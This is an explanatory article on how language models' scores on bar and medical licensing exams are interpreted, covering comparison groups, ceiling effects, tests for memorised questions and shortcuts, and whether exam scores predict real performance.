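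On American bar exams, a score's percentile depends heavily on the comparison group. Most states that use the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which the NextGen exam is replacing, require 270 points out of 400. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) lists the percentile of each score in several groups. In Illinois, a 270 is higher than 58% of February scores but only 37% of July scores. Martínez estimates that it is higher than 31% of scores among people taking the exam for the first time. Among people who passed, 270 is the lowest score, so its percentile is zero.

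February scores are low because many of the candidates failed in July and are trying again. In Illinois in 2025, repeaters made up 71% of February candidates (535 of 754) and 18% of July candidates (407 of 2,268), according to The Bar Examiner's *First-Time Exam Takers and Repeaters in 2025* (2026). About 40% of all candidates passed in February and 74% in July. The counts of repeaters are approximate because someone who failed in another state and then moved to Illinois counts as a first-time candidate.

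The groups also change from year to year. The national average on the multiple-choice half of the exam was 130.8 out of 200 in February 2025, according to *July 2025 MBE Scores Hit Highest Scaled Mean Since 2013* (2025), and 142.4 that July. In July 2026 it was 140.7 (NCBE, 2026). A model with an average score in July 2025 would have gained about four percentile points by July 2026 without improving. Its score also can't be carried over to the NextGen exam, which is scored from 500 to 750. In *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction*, the NCBE tells readers not to compare the two scales.

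### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, around the top 10% of test takers. Half of the exam's points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half come from six essays and two longer tasks in which candidates use supplied documents to draft, for example, a legal memo. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half.

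Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, tried to find out where the percentile came from. The NCBE doesn't publish percentiles for the UBE, and none of the sources OpenAI's technical report cites for its percentiles covers the exam. He found the likely origin in a footnote to a draft paper by the researchers who had run the test. The footnote placed GPT-4 near the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam, which was the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023).

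Martínez replaced this reference population in three steps. He first used the Illinois chart for July 2018, which put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile.

He then removed the repeaters, who make up about 23% of July candidates nationally and average 16 points less than first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half. No official chart covers first-time candidates alone, so he assumed that their scores follow a bell curve, which is defined by its average and standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). Official data put the first-time average at 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The essays are scaled to have about the same average, so he doubled it to get 287.6 for the whole exam. He calculated the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate, since the share of people who fail determines how many standard deviations the pass mark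 lies below the average. His percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the average, which places it above 62% of first-time candidates on this curve.

Finally, he removed the 31% of first-time candidates who scored below 270. GPT-4 beat 62 out of every 100 first-time candidates, but 31 of those 62 had failed, so it beat 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%.

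| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February 2019 | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois candidates, July 2018 | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract puts the model at the 48th percentile of passing candidates on the whole exam, but its results table gives the 45th, which the arithmetic supports.

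The 15th percentile on the essays is the most striking figure in the table but also the least reliable. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed. Some of them would have passed because of their multiple-choice scores, and he acknowledges that the assumption is implausible. GPT-4's score of 140 is only just above the cutoff, so it ranks near the bottom of the remaining group. Including the people who passed with weak essays would probably raise its rank by a few percentile points, which would still leave it well below the middle.

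A small change in score can produce a large change in percentile because many candidates score close to the average. Martínez tested this with two prompts on the multiple-choice half. A bare request to answer the question gave 70.9% correct, which is at the 48th percentile among people who passed. A detailed prompt with sample questions and answers gave the same model 79.5%, which is at the 82nd.

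High percentiles are also easier to reach on a licensing exam than on a competitive one. A law school applicant gains from every extra point on the admission test, while a bar candidate only has to pass, so some of the people GPT-4 outscored could have scored higher if they had wanted to. In NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compares bar candidates to recruits who have to run a mile in seven minutes and have little reason to train for a faster time.

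### The dispute over the essays

The percentiles in the table all depend on GPT-4's score of 298 being correct. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times, and GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, almost the same as the original 75.7%. He had more doubts about the written half and raised three objections to the original marking.

"GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" didn't use the official guidelines to mark the essays. It compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" that Maryland publishes, and nobody outside the state's board knows what marks those answers received. The markers were lawyers, but the paper doesn't report any training as bar examiners. They knew at first that they were marking a model's work, and they skipped the official calibration, in which examiners practise on the same 30 essays until their marks agree. Martínez adds that GPT-4 did much worse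 on other writing exams, reaching only the 8th to 22nd percentile on an American school exam in English literature. If its bar essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time candidates on the written half of the bar exam.

The final version of the original paper, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), gives a total of 297 and describes the marking in more detail. Two of the authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, agreed on each score and tried to be conservative. They then sent samples to other people, who gave scores as high or higher. Katz and colleagues concede that they could not reproduce the official process, but argue that their marks are unlikely to be wrong enough to change the result.

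That argument holds for GPT-4's passing result. With 157 points from the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 needed 113 on the written half to reach 270, and only about 4% of first-time candidates score lower than that. It would have failed only if the markers had been more than 27 points too generous. The percentile is much more sensitive to marking errors, as the effect of nine points shows. Candidates also see all the parts of an essay question at once, whereas Katz and colleagues gave them to GPT-4 separately, after finding that this produced more detailed answers.

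Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, since the pandemic may have harmed students' learning. Neither point addresses the main objection, that most February candidates had already failed at least once. The published paper bases its conclusion on GPT-4's total score and the states' pass marks, which don't depend on any reference population.

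Even on Martínez's figures, GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, which was released months earlier. GPT-4 was at the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates, and GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd.

### Medical exams in Germany and Japan

By 2025 the leading models scored well above the average candidate on many exams, so the choice of comparison group had less effect on whether a model came out ahead, though it still affected the size of the model's apparent lead.

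In *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, Meyer, Karay and colleagues (2025) gave three chatbots 200 German medical questions from the Progress Test Medicine, which about 12,000 students at 19 universities take throughout their degrees to see how much they have learned. DeepSeek answered 96% correctly, Gemini 94% and ChatGPT 92.5%, while the students averaged 35%. This gap of about 60 points overstates the chatbots' advantage over a new doctor, because the questions are at graduate level and students in their first years, who can't answer most of them, pull the average down. The chatbots could also use their web tools.

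Germany's written medical licensing exam is a better comparison. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* reports that, across three sittings, students averaged 76% and GPT-4 averaged 85%. A perfect score would have been only 24 points above the student average.

Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, used a real licensing exam from the start. They gave four models 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 sittings of Japan's national medical exam. The government released the 2025 questions after the training cutoffs of all four models, and the researchers turned off web search where they could. These were the results, with the questions sorted by how many students had answered them correctly:

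| Model | All questions | Easy (at least 90% of students correct) | Difficult (under 70% of students correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 98.4% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5 | 96.3% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96.1% | 98.2% | 87.2% |
| Grok-4 | 95.6% | 98.2% | 90.2% |

All four models passed both sittings under the official rules. A few answer options are "taboo", and candidates who choose them too often fail, but no model chose any.

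The models scored around 290 on the 300-point part of the exam. The 2025 pass mark was 221, and a Japanese exam-preparation school reported a student average of about 230. The government doesn't publish an average, and the true one may be higher. About 90% of candidates passed, and an average of 230 would mean that most of them passed by only a few points. The models' lead is too large for this uncertainty to reverse, but nobody can convert it to a percentile without knowing the spread of the students' scores.

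### Scores near the ceiling

The Japanese results also show that an exam has trouble distinguishing models that get almost everything right. Gemini answered 771 of the 793 questions correctly and Grok 758, and no difference between any two models was statistically significant. The standard error of a 96% score on this many questions is about 0.7 percentage points. Separating a model that is right 96% of the time from one that is right 97% of the time by two standard errors would take about 2,700 questions if the models' errors were unrelated, and a full sitting of the exam has only 400.

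Using only the difficult questions doesn't solve the problem. The models answered between 116 and 124 of the 133 correctly. They were further from a perfect score on these questions, but there are so few of them that chance could easily explain a difference of eight answers.

The remaining errors may also have little to do with medicine. A doctor and a medical student reviewed the models' mistakes and found 31 cases in which a model had chosen several options, always including the correct one, when the exam asked for one. Twelve of GPT-5's 29 errors were of this kind. Another 32 errors, across the four models, came from misreading images, often by confusing left and right on a scan. In 15 cases the model knew the relevant facts but chose the wrong thing to do first. That kind of mistake would worry a hospital, but a single score of 96% gives it the same weight as the others.

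Scores can also bunch together well below 100%. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* lists the top three models in October 2026 at 88.56%, 88.51% and 88.30% on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks that is not a bar exam. Some of the questions that all three miss may be hard, and others may have wrong or debatable answer keys, which would put the highest realistic score below 100%.

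A ceiling on scores also hides differences between a model and strong human candidates. If a top student and a model both score 97%, the exam can't show which of them knows more, because it has too few questions hard enough to separate them. Exam makers only need to decide who passes, so they have no reason to include many questions that only specialists could answer.

### Recent bar exams

Written legal exams still allow a useful comparison between models and human candidates. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, examiners marked a mix of essays by eight models and 42 students without knowing which were which. This avoids one of the main objections to how GPT-4's essays were marked. The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the students 12.0. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the models, with 20 each, one point behind the best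 student. Five of the eight models scored at or below the students' median of 11.5.

The usual pass mark on these Thai questions is 15, so the average student would have failed, and a model could have beaten the average student and still failed. The models matched or beat the students on two questions that reward fairly mechanical application of rules. They lost most of the credit where they covered only one side of a legal distinction the examiners were looking for.

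*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* used a tougher reference group, the top scorers of past years in India. On the multiple-choice exams for Delhi's judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat them by an average of about 20 points at the junior level and 25 at the senior level. The study also had five graders each mark Gemini's and a human candidate's answers to the written exam for advocates who want to file cases in the Supreme Court, leaving out the paper on drafting documents. All five gave the human a higher total, by between 9 and 50 points, though three preferred Gemini's answers on the advocacy and ethics paper.

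*Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) describes the first model to reach the pass mark on the exam's original questions under the official scoring. Many of these questions combine several legal statements, which researchers had split up for earlier systems, making the task easier. The new system is a single model that checks its own answers. Its developers have not yet tested it on the essays, so it can't yet be compared with people who passed the whole exam.

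### Candidates and practitioners

A percentile among exam candidates compares the model with people who don't yet have the job. Martínez calls the last group in his table "qualified attorneys", but their scores come from the day they took the exam, before they had practised. The comparison doesn't show how the model compares with lawyers who have ten years' experience, most of whom have never retaken the exam. If they did, some might score lower than recent graduates because they have forgotten the subjects they don't use. Outscoring them would show that the model remembers more of the syllabus, but their clients would still have good reasons to prefer them.

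Specialist training partly solves this problem, because trainee doctors take exams at known stages of their careers. *Reasoning-optimised large language models reach near-expert accuracy on board-style orthopaedic exams* (Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies in which GPT-3.5 did about as well as a first-year trainee in orthopaedic surgery and GPT-4 approached the level of a senior one. But GPT-4 scored only 49% on a full exam that included many images. In the paper's own test of 702 questions without images, GPT-4 scored 69.7% and OpenAI's o3 scored 93.6%.

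A model with a senior trainee's score doesn't necessarily have a senior trainee's knowledge, since the two may miss different questions. Diniz and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of people who use the same practice website. Models were only somewhat more likely to get a question right if most people did, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.33, although a model with few errors will tend to have a low correlation whichever questions it misses. Their mistakes were more alike. When a model was wrong, it chose the users' most popular wrong answer 61% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. Models may therefore share some misconceptions with people, as well as having gaps of their own.

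Researchers can also compare models with experts directly. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes an experiment at Stanford Law School in which 16 professors wrote answers to 40 questions on contract law. The professors then judged answers without knowing which came from colleagues and which from a language model, and they preferred the model's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This is a stronger result than a high percentile among students, because the model beat specialists in the subject. It applies to explaining contract law, which is a large part of a professor's job but a smaller part of a practising lawyer's.

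## Finding out whether right answers come from memory or shortcuts

A language model can score well on an exam without knowing the subject if its training data included the questions or if it has learned which kind of option tends to be correct. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from knowledge of the subject by the score alone, so they need other evidence.

Licensing exams require a lot of recall, so remembering facts is not a problem in itself. A nurse who recalls the maximum daily dose of a painkiller has learned what the exam tests. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses "memorisation" only for reproducing earlier text almost word for word, which usually fails when the wording changes by more than a little, and warns against treating every correct recall as memorisation. For an exam, it matters whether the model has learned the dose or only that the answer to this question is C.

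### What memorised questions add to a score

Suppose that a model has memorised a share c of an exam's questions and answers a share p of the others correctly. Its score is then

c + (1 − c)p

If a model has memorised a fifth of the paper (c = 0.2) and answers 70% of new questions correctly (p = 0.7), it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76, six points more than it would get on a paper it had never seen. The difference matters most near a pass mark. A model that answers only 55% of new questions correctly would score 64% if it had memorised a fifth of the paper, enough to pass an exam with a 60% pass mark.

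Memorising 20% of the questions barely raises the score of a model that already answers nearly all new questions correctly. If it answers 95% of new questions correctly, it scores 96%. A model that has memorised 80% of the questions and answers only 80% of the rest correctly would also score 96%, so a high score is no evidence that c, the memorised share, is small.

The formula assumes that the memorised questions are as hard as the others and that the model always answers them correctly. If the questions circulating online are mostly easy ones that the model could have answered anyway, contamination adds less to its score.

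### The 2023 argument over GPT-4

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 relied heavily on professional exams. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon objected in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that OpenAI might have tested the model on its own training data. Their best evidence came from programming. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Horace He had found that it solved ten out of ten easy pre-2021 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, but none of ten recent easy ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it produced a link to the right contest, although it had no internet access.

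OpenAI checked its training data for exam questions by searching for three random 50-character strings from each question. Narayanan and Kapoor called this method brittle because it would miss a copy whose names and numbers had been changed.

They could not repeat their date test on the professional exams because they knew of no clean way to sort those questions by date. They therefore had no direct evidence that GPT-4 had memorised medical or legal questions, and they thought the bar exam might have been new. They argued more broadly that memorisation comes in degrees. A model that has never seen a particular bar question has almost certainly seen similar ones, since bar questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work. It can therefore reach the right answer with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs.

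Models have since passed exams published after their training ended, as Liu and colleagues found in Japan, so a model can pass without having memorized the exact questions. Similar questions in the training data could still help, because a new exam follows much the same content outline as earlier ones.

### Searching for copies of the questions

To estimate c, a researcher can search for the questions in text that models may have trained on. Hong and colleagues looked for word sequences that KMMLU, the Korean exam benchmark, shared with the Korean part of FineWeb2, a large public collection of web pages. They flagged 1.88% of the questions. By the formula, memorising all of these would raise a model's score from 70% to about 70.6%. None of the questions in KMMLU-Pro matched, though a collection of web pages may miss official PDFs or predate recent exams.

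The real share could be much higher than 1.88%. Companies rarely publish their training data, so FineWeb2 is a stand-in for it. A search for identical wording also misses translations, paraphrases and forum posts that discuss a question without copying it. Some matches, though, are harmless because the web page has the question without the answer.

Searching the live web has similar limits, and it is slow, so researchers tend to check only a sample. For *PersianMedQA* (2025), a benchmark of Iranian medical residency exams, they searched for fewer than 50 random questions and found no exact copy of the vast majority. Even a sample of 50 with no matches would not rule out that about 6% of the full set was online.

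Some checks test the model directly and don't require access to its training data. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) used a quiz in which a model must pick the original wording of an exam question from among altered copies. A model that does this well has probably seen the original. The quiz detects exposure only to the questions, and the paper notes that the answers are much harder to find online. A separate web search in the study found limited traces of the final exam for medical graduates and none of the exams for specialists.

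*From Small to Large* (2026) tested whether models could reconstruct questions from three medical sets, including MedQA. A model that can complete a long case description word for word has memorised it. Failing to do so is weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the question, because it may remember which answer goes with a question without being able to recite either.

### Using exams that came after the training data

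A cleaner check is to use only exams held after a model's training ended, as JFinBench did. *LLMzSzŁ* (Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues, 2025) contains almost 19,000 multiple-choice questions from the Polish national examination board's school and vocational exams, covering 154 subjects, including mechanics and forestry. It records when each exam appeared, so anyone can test a model on only the exams published after its release, or compare its scores on older and newer ones.

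Models may also score lower on newer exams because those exams are harder. On the Iranian exams, models' accuracy stayed about the same from 2011 to 2024 except for a dip in 2020–21. The researchers think examiners set harder questions then because the pandemic had given students more time to study. If one of those harder exams had been the first after a model's training cutoff, the dip would have looked like proof of contamination.

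Human results from the same years could in principle correct for changes in exam difficulty, but the Polish data show how hard that is. Students' average score in high school biology fell from 43% in 2015 to 26% in 2023, while the models' scores on the multiple-choice questions rose. The students' scores also include written questions, which may have become harder, and the published results do not report the two parts separately.

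A single new exam also has few questions. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested open-weight models on Spain's exam for specialist medical training, using 1,358 questions from before the models' release and 194 from after it. At a score of about 70%, the standard error on 194 questions is 3.3 points. The six-point gain in the example above would be less than two standard errors, so the study could easily have missed it.

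Newer models may also have seen the questions in training, and exam boards sometimes reuse old questions in new exams. The date test therefore needs a new exam for each generation of models, and somebody has to check that exam for repeats.

Jassem and colleagues' data suggest another way to detect memorised answers, which is to check whether a model repeats known mistakes in an answer key. A model that repeats many of them has probably seen the key or copies of it. The researchers found one such mistake, in the key to a 2018 exam on vehicle maintenance, by looking for questions where a model gave the official answer a very low probability. The key said that loyalty programmes are for "insolvent" customers, when it should have said "strategic" ones. A model that had memorised the key would have repeated the error.

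### Rewording the questions

A model that has only memorised a question should do worse when the wording changes. VentureBeat reported that, in the early days of ChatGPT, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found that its answers to the same business school exam problem could vary substantially with small changes in phrasing.

Ul Haq and Cabot tried this more systematically with the two models that had passed all 30 of their sample exams in software testing, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each model they took 87 questions it had answered correctly and altered each one in up to six ways:

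- replacing words with synonyms, so that "which of the following statements" became "which of the given claims"
- adding one neutral sentence
- adding several neutral sentences
- changing the order of the options
- adding irrelevant options
- replacing every option with an irrelevant one and adding "none of above"

A certified software tester confirmed that the changes had not altered what the questions asked. GPT-5 answered 482 of its 515 altered questions correctly (93.6%) and Gemini answered 471 (91.5%). On the questions altered with synonyms, GPT-5 got three wrong and Gemini got eight wrong. GPT-5 made the most errors on the "None of above" questions, getting 12 of about 86 wrong.

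Ul Haq and Cabot conclude that the models understand the subject well but are not completely robust. The figures probably overstate the effect of the changes. The researchers used only questions the models had already answered correctly, so scores could only fall. GPT-5 also answers a little differently each time. Asking it the unaltered questions again would have shown how many of the 33 errors came from ordinary variation rather than the changes.

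High scores on reworded questions don't rule out contamination either. Replacing a few words leaves the topic and the answer options recognisable, so a model may still connect them with an answer it has seen. In the Polish medical study, altering the questions lowered the score of PLLuM-70B, a model built for Polish, substantially more than that of Llama 3.3 70B, a general model of the same size. One possible explanation is that PLLuM-70B had seen more Polish exams because it was trained on more Polish text, but the two models differ in other ways too.

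### Taking away the right answer

A stronger change removes the answer text that a model could recognise. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct one. A model that had learned to associate the question with the old answer could no longer choose it and had to reject every other option instead.

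Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to MedQA. They altered 100 questions, and a clinician kept the 68 in which the new option was clearly right. Six models answered both versions, with instructions to reason step by step:

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% (63 of 68) | 83.8% (57) | 8.8 |
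| o3-mini | 95.6% (65) | 79.4% (54) | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% (60) | 61.8% (42) | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% (63) | 58.8% (40) | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% (58) | 48.5% (33) | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% (55) | 42.6% (29) | 38.2 |

These figures follow the paper's table. Its running text attaches three of the drops to the wrong models.

The two models whose scores fell least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the only ones designed to reason at length before answering. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would have kept its score, because the medicine in the question had not changed. They read the drops as a sign of pattern matching.

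Memory of the test questions is probably only a small part of the explanation. Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested models on the public benchmark MMLU and on a private set of unpublished Spanish university entrance questions. On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on the public set and 50% on the private one. (A fall from 80% to 40% is a loss of 50%.) The private questions were almost certainly not in the training data, yet the models lost nearly as much accuracy on them.

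Some of the remaining drop seems to come from a habit of avoiding "none of the others." Exam writers often include that option, but it is seldom the right one, and a model can learn this from old exams. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the English version of the private questions fell from 72% to 14% when that option was correct. Random guessing would have given at least 25%, so the model was avoiding it. This shortcut would have helped on an ordinary exam, but it is weak evidence of how much the model knew.

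The altered questions may also be harder. On an ordinary medical question, a candidate who is unsure about two options can choose the one that fits better. When the best option is missing, the candidate has to be certain that the second best is wrong. People would presumably lose marks too, but Bedi and colleagues did not test any on the altered questions. To measure the effect, researchers would need to give both versions to human candidates as well. If people fell from 70% to 55% on the altered questions while a model fell from 93% to 84%, the model's nine-point drop would be smaller than theirs and would not count against it.

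*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) did compare models with people, using 100 new questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a bleed in the brain, but the patient has no brain. Another concerns blood pressure in an amputated limb, and OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist. Five physicians averaged 66%, so the questions were hard for people too. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and o1 scored 48%.

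The gap supports the view that those models relied on familiar patterns more than doctors do. But Kim and colleagues designed the questions around a weakness they expected models to have, and questions built around typical human mistakes might have reversed the result. The comparison group was also small, with five physicians, and the models date from around the end of 2024.

Newer models still fail such tests, though much less often. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed the right option from 100 MedQA questions without replacing it and told the models they could decline to answer. GPT-5.5 still chose a wrong option 12% of the time, though with so few questions the true rate could be from 7% to 20%. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) found a similar rate of 14.4% for GPT-5-mini on questions with no valid option, compared with 52.2% for the older and smaller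 GPT-4.1-nano. Changing the order of the options had no detectable effect on three of the four models in the MedQA study, and GPT-5.5 did four points better with the new order. The 2026 tests differ from the one Bedi and colleagues used, so the rates are not directly comparable. GPT-6 has since succeeded GPT-5.5.

### Taking away the picture

If a model can answer a question about an X-ray without seeing the X-ray, it must be using something else. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a study from Microsoft Research, tested this on case questions with images from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. These are quizzes for doctors rather than licensing exams, but they have the same format. The results for four of the six models were:

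| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

Some of these scores are legitimate, since the written case may be enough for a diagnosis. The researchers therefore picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many asked for little more than the diagnosis. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these questions with the images and 37.7% without them. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer.

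Gu and colleagues then replaced the distractors with options taken from other questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, the level expected from guessing, so the model must have been using information in the original set of options. It could have done this in at least two ways. Question writers choose distractors that resemble the right answer, so the option that has most in common with the others is a good guess. Or the model may have seen the question online and recognised it by its options, which are almost the only distinctive text in a question that just asks for the diagnosis. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

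With the images present, replacing the distractors raised GPT-5's score to 90.9%, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out. Changing a question can therefore make it easier as well as harder, which also makes another test harder to interpret. In that test, the researchers took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a distractor the right answer. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been less clear than the originals. GPT-5 still followed the new image about half the time, which a model relying only on memory would not have done.

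The instructions also affect the results. Gu and colleagues told the models to reply only with an option, which encourages guessing. In *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese licensing exams for several health professions, GPT-5 refused to answer 260 questions after the researchers removed the figures. When they told it to guess, it got 25% right, close to the 20% expected by chance, so it had no useful shortcut on those questions and had been right to refuse.

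Exam questions also vary in how much they depend on their pictures. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on the January 2026 exams that Spain uses to select doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists for specialist training. The models received no pictures for the nursing and pharmacy exams but still averaged 71% on the 24 picture questions in the analysis, compared with 95% on the others. A model's score on picture questions is therefore weak evidence that it can interpret pictures, unless someone has also tested it without them.

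### Cues in the options and reasons for the answers

Multiple-choice questions can give away the answer by accident. Writers often make the correct option longer than the others because it needs qualifications to be strictly true. On the 839 valid questions in the four Spanish exams, somebody with no medical knowledge would have scored 34.6% by always picking the longest option, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. A program that also used ten other features, such as an option's position and words like "always", did no better.

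The cue is real, but it could explain only a small part of a score above 90%. García-Hidalgo and colleagues also found that the models scored 1.6 points higher on the questions that the program could solve. These questions were easier for human candidates too, and after adjusting for this, the researchers saw no clear sign that the models relied on the cues. They measured only a handful of surface features, so the models may have used others.

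Researchers can also read the reasons a model gives. On Spain's medical exam, *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* found that open-weight models often chose the right answer but rejected a distractor for a wrong reason. The models were no less confident in those answers. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, scored 77% on 108 questions when it only had to pick an option and 62% when it had to write out its answer. The model judge that marked the reasons caused part of the apparent problem. In one case, it rejected the reasons given by three of the four models, although they made the same argument as the physician.

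The stronger models gave better explanations. In the study by García-Hidalgo and colleagues, Claude Opus reviewed 238 of GPT-5.2's correct answers and found a false statement in only two. Claude Opus classified 59% of the explanations as recalling a fact and 35% as clinical reasoning, although reasoning was more common than recall on the doctors' exam. No clinician checked these labels. A written explanation may differ from the process that produced the answer, so a sound one is better evidence that the model knows the relevant medicine than of how it chose the option.

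### Questions that are hard for people and easy for models

If models answer exam questions the way people do, only better, the questions people find hardest should also be the ones models get wrong most often. Researchers can test this without altering any questions. García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested 12 configurations of their four models, varying the prompt and, for GPT-5.2, the amount of reasoning. The best, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, answered 795 of the 839 questions correctly, or 94.8%. The average candidate answered about 65% correctly on the doctors' exam and 56% on the nurses'.

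For 828 questions, the researchers had both the share of human candidates and the share of the 12 configurations that answered correctly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.40, where 0 would mean no relation. It ranged from 0.30 on the doctors' exam to 0.49 on the psychologists'.

A ceiling effect lowers this correlation, because all 12 configurations answered 668 of the questions correctly and those questions can't be ranked by how hard they were for the models. To measure the effect, the researchers ran a simulation in which people and models found the same questions hard and the models were better by a fixed amount. The simulated correlation was about 0.63, well above the real one. The simulation also produced about 51 questions that most people got wrong and every configuration got right, compared with 147 in the real exams.

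The order of difficulty among questions is therefore different for models than for human candidates. A person who scores 95% has presumably mastered nearly everything that weaker candidates know, plus the difficult material. A model may miss questions that weaker candidates get right, so its total score is a poorer guide to which questions it will miss. An exam board also could not use models to predict with much precision how hard a new question will be for people.

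The simulation rules out only a fixed advantage, and a model whose advantage varied with the type of question might fit the data. The study is also limited because its 12 configurations came from two companies and overlap heavily, each ran only once, and the researchers had totals for the human candidates rather than individual answer sheets.

The low correlation is not evidence of memorisation either. The models date from late 2025, so the January papers should not have been in their training data. Similar questions from earlier years may have been, but García-Hidalgo and colleagues did not test for this. Many questions are hard for people because they concern a rare disease or a detail that candidates forget. A model that has read far more than any student may remember these facts, which could explain the low correlation even if the model had never seen the questions.

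When the models were wrong, they behaved more like people. They chose people's most common wrong answer 63.7% of the time, close to the 64.9% expected if they had picked wrong options in the same proportions as the people who got the question wrong. This fits the earlier result from orthopaedics, where models also tended to choose people's most common mistake. The most likely reason is that some wrong options are more plausible than others, to both models and people.

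At least half of the model configurations correctly answered every question in the Spanish exams that at least 80% of candidates got right. The same was true in the simulation, so we learn little from this beyond the fact that the models scored highly. Exams are also a poor place to look for questions that are easy for people but hard for models. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, told VentureBeat that a biology exam would never ask whether animals are born, live for a while and die, because every candidate knows it. Someone who runs a laboratory or a barnyard has to know it too, but an exam written for people wouldn't reveal a model that didn't.

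## Testing whether exam scores predict performance on real work

A model may know everything an exam covers and still do the job badly. The most direct way to test whether exam scores predict job performance is to compare them with results at work, which testing specialists call checking criterion validity. Researchers have done this many times for doctors, only occasionally for lawyers, and only in the past few years for language models.

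### Doctors' scores and their patients' survival

The best-known American evidence concerns the USMLE, the three-step exam for doctors. John Norcini and colleagues linked the scores of more than 1,750 family doctors and general internists to nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania from 2017 to 2019. The patients had heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, strokes or chronic lung disease. USMLE's *New Study* (2023), the exam programme's own summary, reports that patients of higher-scoring doctors died less often in hospital and went home sooner.

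Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the same records with a method that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying, with a plausible range of 1% to 11%. About 2.7% of the patients died, and a 6% cut in the odds would lower that to about 2.5%, or one fewer death for roughly every 640 patients. The average doctor in the data treated about 87 of these patients in three years, so the difference comes to about one fewer death every 22 years per doctor, which is a small effect for an individual but a large one across a country.

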